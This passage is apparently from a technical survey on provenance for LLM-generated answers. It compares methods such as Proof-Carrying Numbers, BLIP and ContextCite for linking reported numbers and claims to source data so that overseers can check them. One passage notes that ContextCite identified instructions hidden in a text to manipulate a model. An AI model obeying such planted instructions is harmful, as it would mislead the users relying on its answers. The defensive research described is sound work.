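Three SymGen researchers checked by hand whether the references in 20 basketball reports pointed to the values the sentences were about. They found that the references were accurate 99.77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 99.52% for GPT-4. String matching, which searches the finished text for each value in the data and links every match, was right only 35% and 46% of the time. A basketball game in this dataset has about 644 values, many of them the same small numbers, so string matching would be ambiguous even with a better model. Even among the inspectorate's four values, a search for "2" finds both the violations in the South and the inspections in the North.

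Writing named references instead of numbers can make answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 94% of the time in ordinary text but only 66% with references. GPT-4's rate fell from 94% to 88%. In one failure, the model referred to the right figures but picked the wrong company as the highest, probably because references are harder to compare than numbers.

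To test whether the links help people, the researchers recruited 60 participants online and had each check four basketball summaries against a table of statistics. Two of the four summaries had links. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, which the researchers had planted by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by at most 2. Participants received a reward for each correct answer.

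With links, the average time per summary fell by about 20%, from 2.50 to 1.98 minutes. Participants were no better at finding the errors, but they rated their confidence in their answers slightly higher, at 4.63 out of 5 instead of 4.44.

This test favored SymGen because the links pointed to the planted errors. In a practice example, a summary gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37, and hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. The study planted no errors in the words around the numbers. With such errors, the added confidence could do harm, since a link on a correct number may reassure a reader about a false sentence.

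Later systems have used the same division of labor. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) uses software to fill in private details such as patient names and record where each one starts and ends. The software also adjusts the grammar, for example changing the German name Fehling to Fehlings where the sentence needs it. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) counts an answer as fully faithful only if every reported number traces back to a verified tool output. The tutorial also measures how often, when a check fails, the system reports the failure and its cause instead of giving numbers.

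### Proof-Carrying Numbers: software checks before display

SymGen can't control a number that the model types directly. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal, handles such numbers in the display software. The model types the digits and wraps them in a tag that names a stored record, which Solatorio calls a claim. Before displaying the answer, the software looks up the claim and compares its number with the one the model typed. It displays a matching number with a verification mark, a mismatched number with a warning, and an untagged number with no mark.

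A claim has seven fields. The middle column below is Solatorio's example, and the last column shows how a text-to-SQL system could store the manager's total:

| Field | World Bank example | Inspectorate example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | clm_7ef6 | c1 |
| Indicator | GDP growth | Total violations |
| Entity | Philippines | North |
| Time | 2024 | 2026 |
| Value | 5.7 | 7 |
| Unit | % | violations |
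| Metadata | Dataset version | The query and when it ran |

With the query stored in the metadata, an overseer can trace the 7 in the sentence to the claim, then use database provenance methods to trace the claim to rows i2, i4, s1 and s2.

What counts as a match depends on a policy, which can permit one or more of these rules:

| Rule | A number passes if |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | It equals the stored value |
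| Rounded | It and the stored value are the same after rounding to a set number of decimals |
| Alias | Multiplying it by an approved factor, such as a thousand, gives the stored value |
| Tolerance | It is within a set margin of the stored value, and the text includes a word such as "about" |

Solatorio suggests that the organization that publishes the data could also publish the policy on how closely a number must match. A drug dose might need an exact match, while economic growth is usually given to one decimal place.

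The paper proves several properties of this design. Soundness means that if the software marks a number as verified, at least one stored claim matches it under the policy. The fail-closed property means that a number gets no mark if it has no tag, if its tag refers to a claim that doesn't exist, or if it fails the comparison. The model can't get a number marked by writing "verified" or a tick next to it, because the software ignores such text when assigning marks. A stricter policy can remove marks but never add any.

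The proofs are only a line or two long because the properties follow almost directly from how the check works. This simplicity helps an overseer, who needs to trust a short piece of ordinary code instead of a language model. The claims also have to be genuine, and Solatorio describes how digital signatures could reveal tampering.

The proofs don't show how many numbers will get a mark, because that depends on how often the model adds tags. Solatorio reports no measurement of this, but says early experiments suggest "reasonable recall" and more testing is needed. If a model tagged 60 of the 100 numbers in a report, the other 40 would appear without marks even if they were all correct, and readers might learn to ignore missing marks.

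Numbers the model calculates itself are another gap. If it writes that violations in the North rose by 3 from the previous year, no claim records the 3, and Solatorio leaves such derived values to future work. A text-to-SQL system can avoid the problem by having the database do the subtraction and storing the result as a claim. SymGen lets the model write the calculation as a formula, which the parser then evaluates. The reader can inspect the formula, but it may be wrong. In one published example, the model added 1 to the values for no reason.

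### When 6 counts as 5.7

Early in the paper, Solatorio treats it as an error when a model reports the Philippines' 2024 growth as 6% instead of the official 5.7%. Later, 6 passes the check against 5.7 because the policy allows rounding to the nearest whole number. It would fail if the policy only allowed rounding to one decimal place. Readers therefore need to know the policy to understand what a mark means.

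The rounding rule is looser than it looks because it rounds both numbers. Under the whole-number policy, a displayed 6.4 also passes against a stored 5.7, since both round to 6. A reader who saw "6.4%" with a mark would reasonably assume that the decimal was correct. The software could prevent this by rounding only the stored value and requiring the displayed number to equal the result.

The alias rule has a similar weakness. Solatorio defines it so that "7" matches a stored value of 7,000 whenever a thousand is an approved factor, even if the text doesn't include the word "thousand". The tolerance rule, by contrast, requires a word such as "about".

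Exact matching causes the opposite problem. In a sample run, the stored growth rate was 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69, so the software added a warning that most readers would find pointless. The model also called the growth rate "projected". Nothing in the record it received indicated a projection, and the software had no way to check the word.

SymGen avoids accidental rounding because the parser copies the value exactly as stored. But few readers want 14 decimals, so someone has to choose a rounding rule there too.

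### The right number in a false sentence

Neither Proof-Carrying Numbers nor SymGen checks the words around a number. If the model writes that the Philippines' GDP fell by 5.7% in 2024, Proof-Carrying Numbers adds its mark because 5.7 matches the number in the claim, without checking the word "fell". SymGen would insert the same 5.7 with a correct link. The inspectorate's false sentence, "Seven sites in the North had violations", also passes if the model ties "Seven" to the total of 7.

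Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, show how easily models attach a wrong description to a real figure. They asked GPT-4.1 for the net inflow (money invested minus money withdrawn) into a category of Indian investment funds. The data contained a single figure, 84,955, labelled "growth", and the model replied that the net inflow was 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). That figure was the change in the funds' total assets, and the net inflow was 29,329 crore.

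Three models answered 14 questions with vague records like this one, each asked in three wordings, and got 96 of 126 answers wrong. When they received all the candidate figures with clear labels, they got only 7 wrong. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol did better with the vague records, giving 38 wrong answers and mostly pointing out the gap or asking the user.

These results favor stored claims with precise names, but precise names may not be enough. In another test on three small models, Yadav and colleagues kept the single record and renamed its fields to describe what each one measured. When the figure was closely related to the one the user wanted, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow, the models still mislabeled it in 57 of 72 answers, compared with 59 before the renaming. A second model that judged the answers caught mislabeled figures only when it also received a description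 of each field. A person checking the answers would probably need those descriptions too.

### The wrong field with the right value

A reference can also be wrong while the sentence is true. Suppose the model writes that inspectors found 2 violations in the South but refers to north.inspections, whose value is also 2. SymGen displays a correct sentence with a wrong link. Proof-Carrying Numbers marks the 2 as verified because the value matches the claim the tag refers to, and the matching rules don't compare the claim's indicator or entity with the words of the sentence.

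The mistake matters once the data changes. If a clerk corrects the Cedar inspection, i5, from 2 violations to 3 and SymGen fills in the same text again, the sentence still gives 2. Proof-Carrying Numbers would mark that outdated 2 as verified because the North still has two inspections.

In the basketball tests, fewer than 0.5% of SymGen's references pointed to the wrong value, so this error may be rare. But MIT EECS notes that a person checking the answer may not realize that the model has cited the wrong variable. The display could help by showing the claim's own description next to the number. For example, "Inspections, North, 2026: 2" would look out of place in a sentence about violations in the South.

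Solatorio proves that a marked number matches a stored claim. The proof doesn't establish that the model chose the right claim or that the sentence is true, and it doesn't rule out a mistake in the query. For example, if the query leaves out the year, the stored claim holds 11, and the number in "Inspectors found 11 violations in the North in 2026" is still marked. Solatorio warns that users may mistake the mark for a guarantee of the whole answer.

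### Fixing the direction along with the number

Software can also control some of the words. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose claim-locked reporting, which settles each statement before the model starts writing. For each finding, software stores the source, the numbers, whether the effect is an increase or a decrease, and how strongly the text may state the finding. It then writes the numbers and the direction of the effect, and the model adds only the connecting text.

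The researchers compared this with a hybrid template, in which the model chooses the values for each slot and software writes them out. That resembles SymGen, except that the model supplies values instead of names. Human reviewers read 120 short reports on clinical trials from each method and left out the few with no clear direction:

| Method | Correct direction | Reversed direction | Share reversed |
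| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free writing | 103 | 14 | 12.0% |
| Hybrid template | 102 | 17 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 116 | 0 | 0% |

Filling slots therefore did nothing to stop reversed directions. Claim-locked reporting produced none, but the software received the correct direction from human labels in the dataset. This result shows only that the writing step preserves the direction, and a real system would first have to determine the direction correctly.

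Checking that the numbers match isn't enough. In one of the reversed reports, the model gave the correct figures but described the trial's decrease as an increase. FActScore, an automatic checker that splits a text into small facts and looks for support for each one, gave this report a perfect score. It gave zero to a correct report of an increase from 2.77 to 5.76, because the source had no similar wording for the direction.

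Claim-locked reporting can also keep a number with its context. In a study of brain scans, 10,041 connections between brain regions appeared to differ between obese and normal-weight participants. After the analysis adjusted for body mass index, the measure that defined the two groups, only 8 remained. Reporting only the 10,041 would be accurate but would suggest that obesity has an effect as a separate category, which the full analysis doesn't support. Claim-locked reporting stores both numbers as a single finding, so the model can't report one without the other.

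The reports' content also varied less. When Fan and colleagues repeated the brain-scan reports on the same data, the numbers included overlapped by 98.5% between runs, compared with 61.1% for the hybrid template and 32.3% for free writing. The model also took less time, a median of 77 seconds per report compared with 124 for the hybrid template. But a person has to define the permitted kinds of statement for each subject in advance. For the inspectorate, "violations in a region rose or fell between two years" would be easy to define. But a system limited to such statements couldn't write that Birch seems to be getting worse at managing its risks, which may be what the manager most wants to know.

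## When the model reads the rows itself

A recorded value can support a number in an answer only if a query produced that value. When the model reads the rows in its prompt instead, there is no defined computation to trace. An overseer can still narrow down which rows the answer depends on, either by limiting how many rows the model receives in each call or by testing afterwards which ones it needs to produce the answer.

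### One row at a time or all at once

Suppose each inspection comes with a written note, and the manager asks which inspections found a fire risk. SQL can't judge what a note means, so the system might use a semantic operator, a database operation that a language model carries out. A semantic filter gives the model one row at a time and keeps the rows for which the model outputs yes. *PROBE* (2026) defines the filter's output as exactly those rows, without assuming the model's answers are right.

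This is enough for row-level lineage. If i4 is in the output, the model returned yes for i4, and no other row influenced that answer because the call contained no other row. The overseer doesn't know why the model returned yes, but can read the one note and decide whether the answer is right. If the manager wants to know how many inspections found a fire risk, SQL can count the yeses, and the overseer can trace that count like any other.

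Larger calls give weaker links. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, describe a database engine with five semantic operators. In their basic form, these work as follows:

| Semantic operator | Rows in each call | Calls for 1,000 rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter: keep the rows that fit a description | 1 | 1,000 |
| Projection: extract something from each row | 1 | 1,000 |
| Sort: order the rows by a described quality | 2 | About 500,000 |
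| Join: pair up matching rows from two tables | 2 | 1 million, if both tables have 1,000 rows |
| Aggregate: combine the rows, for example in a summary | All | 1 |

If the rows don't fit into one call, an aggregate processes them in chunks and merges the partial results, as Lee, Yeom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evergreen*. Either way, the only safe lineage for the output is every row in the input, which is correct but doesn't help the overseer.

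Calls cost money, so engineers have a reason to put more rows into each call. *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (2025) does this for joins, and Qi and colleagues do it for filters and projections too. They warn that the results can differ from those of separate calls. If the model judges 20 notes together, the note for i4 could affect its answer on i5, so the lineage of each answer grows from one row to 20. Their system first tries batching on a small part of the data and abandons it if too many answers change. This limits the effect on accuracy, but batched answers still can't be traced to a single row.

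### Rows that reproduce the answer

If the model has read the whole table in one call, only a test afterwards can link its answer to particular rows. BLIP, a system by Lin and colleagues, reruns the model on parts of the input to find a small part that gives the same answer.

Let L(T, Q) be the answer that model L gives to question Q about text T. A selection P of the sentences in T, kept in their original order, is a verifiable provenance if L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q). For a table, the definition uses rows instead of sentences. Equivalent answers can differ in wording, such as "2012" and "year 2012", so a language model checks whether they mean the same thing. Five models were right 90% to 97% of the time when tested on this task with 2,000 labelled pairs of sentences.

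The whole text always meets this definition, so Lin and colleagues add two stricter ones:

- A verifiable provenance is minimal if removing any single sentence changes the answer.
- It is strictly minimal if no smaller selection from it gives the answer.

Suppose the manager asks which region had an inspection with more than five violations in 2026, and the model answers "North". Rows i4 and s2 are a strictly minimal provenance if the model still answers "North" when given only those two rows, but not when given just one of them or none.

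A verifiable provenance resembles a witness, with the model in place of the query. But additional rows can change a model's answer, while they can't overturn a witness for a positive query. Lin and colleagues therefore define two forms of monotonicity. A task is strongly monotonic if adding any sentences from the text to a verifiable provenance always gives another verifiable provenance. It is weakly monotonic if, starting from any verifiable provenance, the remaining sentences can be added one at a time in at least one order without the answer ever changing.

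Their theorem states that in a weakly monotonic task, every minimal provenance is also strictly minimal. The proof has a gap because it assumes that the sentences can be added in an order that passes through the minimal provenance, but the definition guarantees only some order that ends at the full text.

A counterexample needs just four rows: w, x, y and z. Suppose the model gives the original answer from {w}, {w, z}, {w, x, z}, {w, x, y} and all four rows, but from no other selection. The task is weakly monotonic, since we can add z, then x, then y to {w} without changing the answer, and we can likewise add z to {w, x, y}. Removing any one row from {w, x, y} changes the answer, so that selection is minimal. It isn't strictly minimal, though, because w alone is enough.

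The theorem does hold for strongly monotonic tasks. If a smaller selection inside a minimal one gave the answer, every selection between the two would also give it. One of those is the minimal selection with a single sentence removed, which by definition doesn't give the answer.

To measure strong monotonicity, Lin and colleagues started from a minimal provenance for each question, added other sentences at random in 100 different ways and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It did in 88% to 94% of trials on average, depending on the model. They report this as the percentage of strongly monotonic tasks, but it is an average over trials. If every question passed 90 of its 100 trials, the average would be 90% and no task would be strongly monotonic. An overseer should therefore expect some minimal selections to contain rows that the model doesn't need. Reading those rows takes a little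 extra time, but the selection still reproduces the answer.

### Prune, then refine

Each additional row doubles the number of possible selections, so BLIP can't test them all. Even starting from the full text and removing one sentence at a time took more than two hours per question on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and cost over 100 times as much as asking the question.

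BLIP saves most of this work by first discarding large parts of the text. For the question about the region with more than five violations in one inspection, a run could go like this:

1. BLIP divides the eight rows into four blocks of two and ranks the blocks by how relevant they seem to the question and answer. Suppose the block with i3 and i4 comes first and the block with s2 and s3 comes second.
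2. It asks the question about i3 and i4 alone. Neither row mentions a region, so the model can't answer.
3. It adds s2 and s3. The model now answers "North", which ends the pruning phase.
4. It tries to remove each of the four rows, starting from the end. The answer stays the same without s3 and without i3, so BLIP drops both. It changes without s2 or without i4, so BLIP keeps them.
5. It goes through the remaining rows again. Neither can go, so the result is i4 and s2.

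This takes eight calls, but each contains at most four rows. A poor ranking only makes BLIP read more blocks, because the last step ensures that the result is minimal whatever the ranking.

In the experiments, BLIP used 20 blocks. If the top eight or so don't reproduce the answer, it stops adding blocks one by one and switches to a binary search, which halves the range of possible cut-off points each time. When it refines a long selection, it tries removing one sentence, then two, then four, and goes back to one after a failure. Working from the end also saves money, because consecutive prompts begin with the same text, and the providers of the two models Lin and colleagues used charged a half or a quarter of the normal price for repeated text.

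### How well it worked

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on five sets of 500 questions, each about a different document. The next table gives the results for gpt-4o-mini, and gemini-2-flash had similar results. The last two columns show how often two simpler methods found sentences that reproduced the answer. One retrieves the tenth of the text most similar to the question, and the other has gpt-4o list the sentences behind its answer.

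| Documents | Share of text BLIP returned | Cost relative to the question | Retrieval reproduces the answer | gpt-4o's list reproduces the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific papers (Qasper) | 3.3% | 1.3 | 78% | 65% |
| Wikipedia (NL_DEV) | 4.6% | 1.1 | 69% | 77% |
| Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 7.9% | 1.1 | 55% | 79% |
| Contracts (CUAD) | 2.8% | 1.4 | 62% | 71% |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 11.3% | 1.2 | 49% | 76% |

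BLIP's own selections reproduced the answer every time, which is expected because BLIP only returns selections that have passed that test. Their small size and the short search time are more informative. Finding the evidence added 4 to 10 seconds, not counting the ranking, which the researchers prepared in advance.

A better test is whether BLIP finds the right rows. Two further sets of 100 questions, about movies and restaurants, come with a list of the table rows each answer depends on. Each prompt contained about 64,000 tokens of tables. BLIP's selection always included all the correct rows, and for 96% to 100% of questions it included nothing else. When the models listed the rows themselves, their lists matched exactly for 58% to 83% of questions. In the restaurant tables, retrieving a tenth of the rows found the correct ones more often than the models' lists matched exactly, but it could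 return 106 rows for a question that depended on one.

These are strong results for questions that look up and combine specific rows. But the models are old, and newer ones may list their own evidence more accurately or behave differently when part of the table is missing.

Eight people then rated the evidence for answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. They gave BLIP's selections an average of 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for retrieved passages. They also found that BLIP's selections contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for retrieved passages. When given no evidence, they usually searched by keyword and skimmed about 18 matches to find the relevant passage.

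Participants rated BLIP's evidence least useful for police reports. One selection named an officer as "involved" and "reporting", which was enough for the model to conclude that the officer had used force, but participants couldn't tell from those words whether that was true. The study measured only how useful people found the evidence, not whether it helped them catch wrong answers.

### The right answer from the wrong rows

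A selection of text can reproduce the model's answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a scientific paper appeared. The paper's reference list happens to include another work from the same year, and the model gives the correct year from that reference alone. The reference is a verifiable and minimal selection, but it isn't evidence of when the paper appeared.

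They reply that only a person can tell good evidence from bad here, so BLIP can keep returning different selections until the user finds one convincing. The extra selections help if the user notices that the first is about the wrong paper. Looking for up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question.

Averages are another problem, because a model can reproduce the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the 3 alone. Lin and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to positive queries and to aggregates that can only grow as rows are added, such as counts and sums of positive numbers. This excludes conditions on a count, such as a query for officers who appear at most three times in a file. A minimal selection might contain one mention of each officer, which doesn't show that there are no more than three. For questions that depend on exact comparisons, Lin and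 colleagues recommend text-to-SQL with ordinary database provenance.

Negative answers are just as easy to reproduce. If the manager asks whether anyone inspected Cedar in 2025, the model can answer "no" whether it reads all eight rows, only s3 or only i1. But a small selection cannot show that the rest of the table contains no such inspection. This matters for the benchmark results because 71% of the questions about contracts and 41% of those about medical research were yes-or-no.

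A model may also know the answer from its training. If someone asks for the capital of France, the model can answer "Paris" whether or not the table of capitals has a row for France. Lin and colleagues offer no solution for this case. A simple check is to ask the question once without any rows. Khan and Bhuyan used a similar control in their experiment on citations. They measured how often the model cited a passage with and without the words they had planted, so that they could attribute the difference to those words. BLIP tries an empty text only if it has already reduced the selection to one sentence, so it can miss that an answer needs no rows.

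If the model gives the same answer without the table, the overseer knows that reproducing the answer is no evidence that it came from the data. The table may still have influenced the original answer.

The most serious problem is that BLIP can hide an error the model makes consistently. Suppose the inspectorate later adds a note that i4 was a typing mistake and Birch had no violations in 2026. If the model overlooks this note, it still answers that the North had an inspection with more than five violations. Removing the note doesn't change that answer, so BLIP leaves the note out. The overseer receives i4 and s2, which seem to confirm the answer, and never sees the note that contradicts it.

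Lin and colleagues say that a wrong answer can have no correct provenance, because no evidence would lead a person to the same answer. This holds for a simple misreading, such as when the model answers "South" and BLIP returns i4 and s2, where the overseer can see that Birch is in the North. It doesn't hold when the contradicting evidence is elsewhere in the text, because i4 and s2 would lead a person to the same wrong answer. An overseer who uses BLIP on long documents therefore also needs to search for contradicting passages.

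Their definition also excludes ambiguous questions, such as one about a company's revenue that doesn't specify a month, quarter or year. If the model uses the quarterly figure without saying so, it will probably use it again when it receives only the row with that figure. Random variation between runs is a smaller concern. When the researchers repeated questions 50 times with the models set to pick the most likely word at each step, an average of at least 97% of the answers to a question had the same meaning.

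### Enough for the model, enough for a person, or used

Suppose the manager asks which region had more violations in 2026, and the model answers "North". The rows "behind" this answer could mean three different things:

| Property | Rows for this answer |
| --- | --- |
| Enough for the model | Perhaps i4 and s2, because a model that receives only a 6 in the North may answer "North" |
| Enough for a person | All three inspections from 2026 and all three site rows, because the person has to compare 7 with 2 |
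| Used by the model | Unknown, because the model may have added up both regions or just picked the largest number |

BLIP tests whether a set of rows is enough for the model to answer the question. Lin and colleagues call evidence that is enough for a person "true provenance", and their results on movie and restaurant tables show that the same rows can be enough for both. But these may not be the rows the model used, even for a simple question. Asked whether the North had any violations in 2026, the model might rely on i2 and s1 when it has the whole table, while BLIP returns i4 and s2.

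### Predicting the cells a person needs

The easiest way to give a person evidence for an answer is to have the model name the cells that support it, but small models do this badly. In *VITAB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave open models with about 4 billion parameters a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked them to name the supporting cells. The models named the right cells 34% of the time when the table was an image, 26% when it was plain text with columns, and less than 1% when it was in JSON, a nested text format that programs use to exchange data. Yet the same models answered about half of the questions correctly in each format. With plain text, they named the right row 72% of the time but the right column only 30%, so a user might rely on such a citation for the row but check the column.

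Larger models also had trouble with this in *Table-Text Alignment* (Ho, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Four researchers marked the smallest set of cells needed to judge each of 372 claims from computer science papers. GPT-4o scored about 88 out of 100 for judging whether the claims were true, but at most 35 for choosing the same cells as the researchers. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 51 on the cells, while two people who marked them independently scored 78.

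Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't reason faithfully. The scores alone can't establish that, because listing row and column numbers is a separate task from judging a claim, and a claim may have more than one valid set of supporting cells. Their other experiment is more useful to an overseer. They gave four models only the cells that people had marked. Three judged the claims better than with the full table and the fourth did slightly worse, so evidence that is enough for a person was usually enough for these models too.

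TraceBack tries to predict such cells more reliably by dividing the work into steps. Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026) describe it in *TRACEBACK*. Suppose someone asks how far Alder's violations fell between 2025 and 2026, and the answer is 3. No cell contains this 3, so searching for the number wouldn't help. TraceBack would use a language model to:

1. choose the columns that matter, here site, year and violations;
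2. write a filter that keeps only the rows for Alder, i1 and i2;
3. split the question into smaller ones, such as "How many violations did Alder have in 2025?";
4. link each smaller question to its cells, here the 4 in i1 and the 1 in i2, with their sites and years;
5. link those cells to the words of the answer.

Anvekar and colleagues also built a benchmark, CiteBench, because they found errors in the evidence labels of existing ones. In a sample of 500 examples from FetaQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, 55% of the labels were wrong, often because they marked unnecessary cells. For CiteBench, people marked the cells that support each phrase in about 1,500 answers. With GPT-4o, TraceBack achieved these results:

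| Source of the tables | Cited rows that were correct | Correct rows that it found | Cited cells that were correct | Correct cells that it found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia (ToTTo) | 71% | 80% | 74% | 67% |
| Wikipedia (FetaQA) | 94% | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| Airline financial reports (AITQA) | 97% | 97% | 52% | 95% |

When GPT-4o named the cells directly, after seeing a few examples, no more than 27% of the cells it cited were correct on any of the three sets. Much of the improvement comes from splitting the question. Without that step, the share of correct cells on FetaQA fell from 90% to 65%. Narrowing down the table first helped on the Wikipedia tables, but on the financial reports it lowered the share of correct cells from 86% to 52%.

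TraceBack works on one table at a time, so the inspectorate would have to join Inspections and Sites before using it for a question about regions. It also doesn't test the model that wrote the answer, and would predict much the same cells if a person had written the 3 or the model had guessed it. It can therefore help check whether the table supports an answer, but its links are predictions and can be wrong. On the ToTTo tables, it missed a third of the cells that a person would need.

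### Measuring influence

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing what the model used. It distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it. If the model misreads i4 and writes that Birch had 60 violations, a method that looks for support may find nothing, but one that looks for causes should point to i4, so the overseer can see what went wrong. If the model took the answer from its training, no row should get a high score.

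ContextCite removes random sets of rows or sentences and measures how the probability of the original answer changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

score of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that source raises the score. The score is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the original answer. The formula uses this score instead of p because the score can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 reruns were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

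Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on news summaries and two sets of questions. ContextCite predicted the effect of removing sources better than methods based on the model's internal attention or on similarity of meaning. Llama-3-8B also recognized its own wrong answers better when it received only the sources ContextCite scored highest than when it received the whole text. When the researchers hid instructions in the text to manipulate the model, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An overseer could use this to find a planted sentence in a file too long to read.

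ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, so it won't work with a service that returns only text. Its weights describe how the model behaves on incomplete inputs, which may differ from how the model handled the full table.

A list of weights also can't distinguish rows that work together from rows that can replace each other. Suppose only two rows matter, and an answer scores 1 when the model gives it and 0 when it doesn't. If the model needs both rows, fitting the formula to all four combinations gives each row a weight of 0.5 and sets the constant b to −0.25. If either row is enough, the weights are still 0.5, but b is 0.25. How-provenance represents the first case as a product and the second as a sum. An overseer who sees two equal weights has to remove a row and ask the model again to find out whether the answer would change without it.

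## Why summaries escape exact provenance

The manager might ask for a summary instead of a single fact, for example how safety has changed since 2025. A model that reads the eight rows could reply: "Safety worsened in the North, driven by Birch, while Alder improved." An overseer can look up the numbers behind this sentence, but the sentence as a whole has no exact provenance. The argument that no free-form summary can have it rests on three premises:

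1. Exact provenance needs an operation whose effect on each row has a definition.
2. Free-form summarizing has no such definition.
3. Rerunning the model on fewer rows can't replace the definition, because it takes a judgment to decide whether two summaries are equivalent.

### Why the premises hold

A positive query meets the first premise, because everyone who applies the rules of how-provenance to it gets the same polynomial.

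The instruction "summarize the inspections" has no comparable rules, because it doesn't specify which facts belong in the summary. One good summary might give the totals for each region, and another might mention only Birch. Row i3, where the inspector found no violations at Birch in 2025, matters to "violations at Birch rose from 0 to 6" but not to "Birch had the most violations in 2026". So nobody can say whether i3 contributes to a summary until that summary is written.

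The same limit applies to summaries of text. According to *GenerationPrograms* (2025), linking each sentence precisely to its sources requires either a record of every operation on the text or a summary made entirely of copied sentences. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a technical report on summaries for analysts, proposes a compromise in which software selects important sentences from the sources and a model paraphrases them. The selection is easy to trace, but provenance remains undefined for the paraphrase.

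BLIP tests which rows reproduce the answer, so it doesn't need a definition. This works when the answer is "North". But suppose BLIP removes i1 and the model writes "Violations at Birch rose sharply in 2026." A manager deciding where to send inspectors might consider this the same summary, but the manager of the Alder site would not.

In one version of their instructions, Lin and colleagues told the model judging equivalence to treat any difference in factual content as a difference in meaning. By that standard, a rerun that drops any detail fails, so BLIP might have to return most of the table. A looser standard would shorten the list of rows, but the list would then depend on how loose the standard was.

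Errors in the judgments also add up. In their tests on single sentences, judgments were right about 94% of the time on average. At that rate, if the errors are independent, the chance that eight judgments in a row are right is about 61%. Whole summaries are probably harder to compare than single sentences.

### Summaries that only collect

Lin and colleagues are more optimistic about some summaries. They treat "summarize all medical aspects in the document" like a count, which can only grow as the input grows. On this view, a summary is a collection of relevant items, and each item can keep a link to its source.

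Exact provenance works for some requests. If a manager asks for a list of the 2026 inspections that found violations, and the answer has three items, each item comes from one row. A new inspection might add an item, but it can't make the existing ones false.

The sentence about the North is different because new data can make it false. If an inspector visits Alder again in 2026 and finds 5 violations, Alder's total for the year goes from 1 to 6, and "Alder improved" becomes false. The same can happen to any statement about a trend, a ranking or the absence of something, and these are usually the statements people want from a summary. Lin and colleagues' view therefore holds for the items a summary collects, but not for the comparisons between them.

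### One sentence, part by part

Although no query corresponds to the whole sentence, queries can support parts of it:

| Part of the sentence | What a query can show | What the words add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Safety worsened in the North" | Violations rose from 4 to 7 | Total violations are the right measure of safety |
| "driven by Birch" | Birch rose by 6 and Alder fell by 3 | Something at Birch caused the rise |
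| "while Alder improved" | Violations fell from 4 to 1 | Fewer violations mean a safer site |
| Nothing about Cedar | Cedar had 2 violations in 2026 and no inspection in 2025 | Cedar doesn't matter here |

Whether safety "worsened" depends on the measure. The average number of violations per inspection also rose, from 2 to 3.5, and the number of inspections that found violations rose from one to two. But one site got better and one got worse. The table also doesn't record how serious each violation was. If Alder's four violations in 2025 were blocked fire exits and Birch's six in 2026 were missing signs, the North may have become safer. The query supports "violations rose", and the model inferred the change in safety from that.

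Ho and colleagues had similar trouble when they marked the table cells behind scientific claims. They list subjective wording, such as "substantial" or "a large margin", as one of five reasons a claim can be hard to check against a table.

"Driven by" has an arithmetic meaning and a causal one. The North's increase of 3 is Birch's increase of 6 minus Alder's decrease of 3, and without Birch the region's total would have fallen from 4 to 1. A query can compute these figures, so "Birch accounts for the whole increase" could have exact provenance. But most readers will take "driven by" to mean that conditions at Birch deteriorated. The same numbers would appear if a stricter inspector had visited Birch in 2026, or if the inspector in 2025 had barely looked. The tables have no column for the inspector, so we can't use a query to tell which explanation is correct.

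### Quotation, compression and inference

An overseer would find the sentence easier to check if each link showed how the model had used the source. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, train a model to do this for answers based on documents. After each sentence, the model names the source sentences it relied on and labels each link with one of three types:

- **Quotation:** the answer copies the source, with at most small changes in grammar.
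- **Compression:** the answer condenses one or more source sentences and keeps the key information.
- **Inference:** the answer states a conclusion that the source supports but doesn't state.

The training data came from a public collection of questions, source documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed links and labels for each answer sentence. Three annotators removed unusable or badly formatted examples, and three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported the answer and whether each label was right. On average, an answer has about four annotated sentences with roughly two links each. Quotation is the most common type.

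The trained model, also called GenProve, started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Human raters scored the answers and each type of link from 0 to 5 on 200 test examples:

| Model | Answer text | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenProve | 4.29 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.24 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 4.03 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |

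All four models wrote good answers, but their links were much weaker when the answer went beyond the source's wording. Even after training, only about 55% of GenProve's links matched the experts' in both source sentence and type, and GenProve found about 51% of the experts' links.

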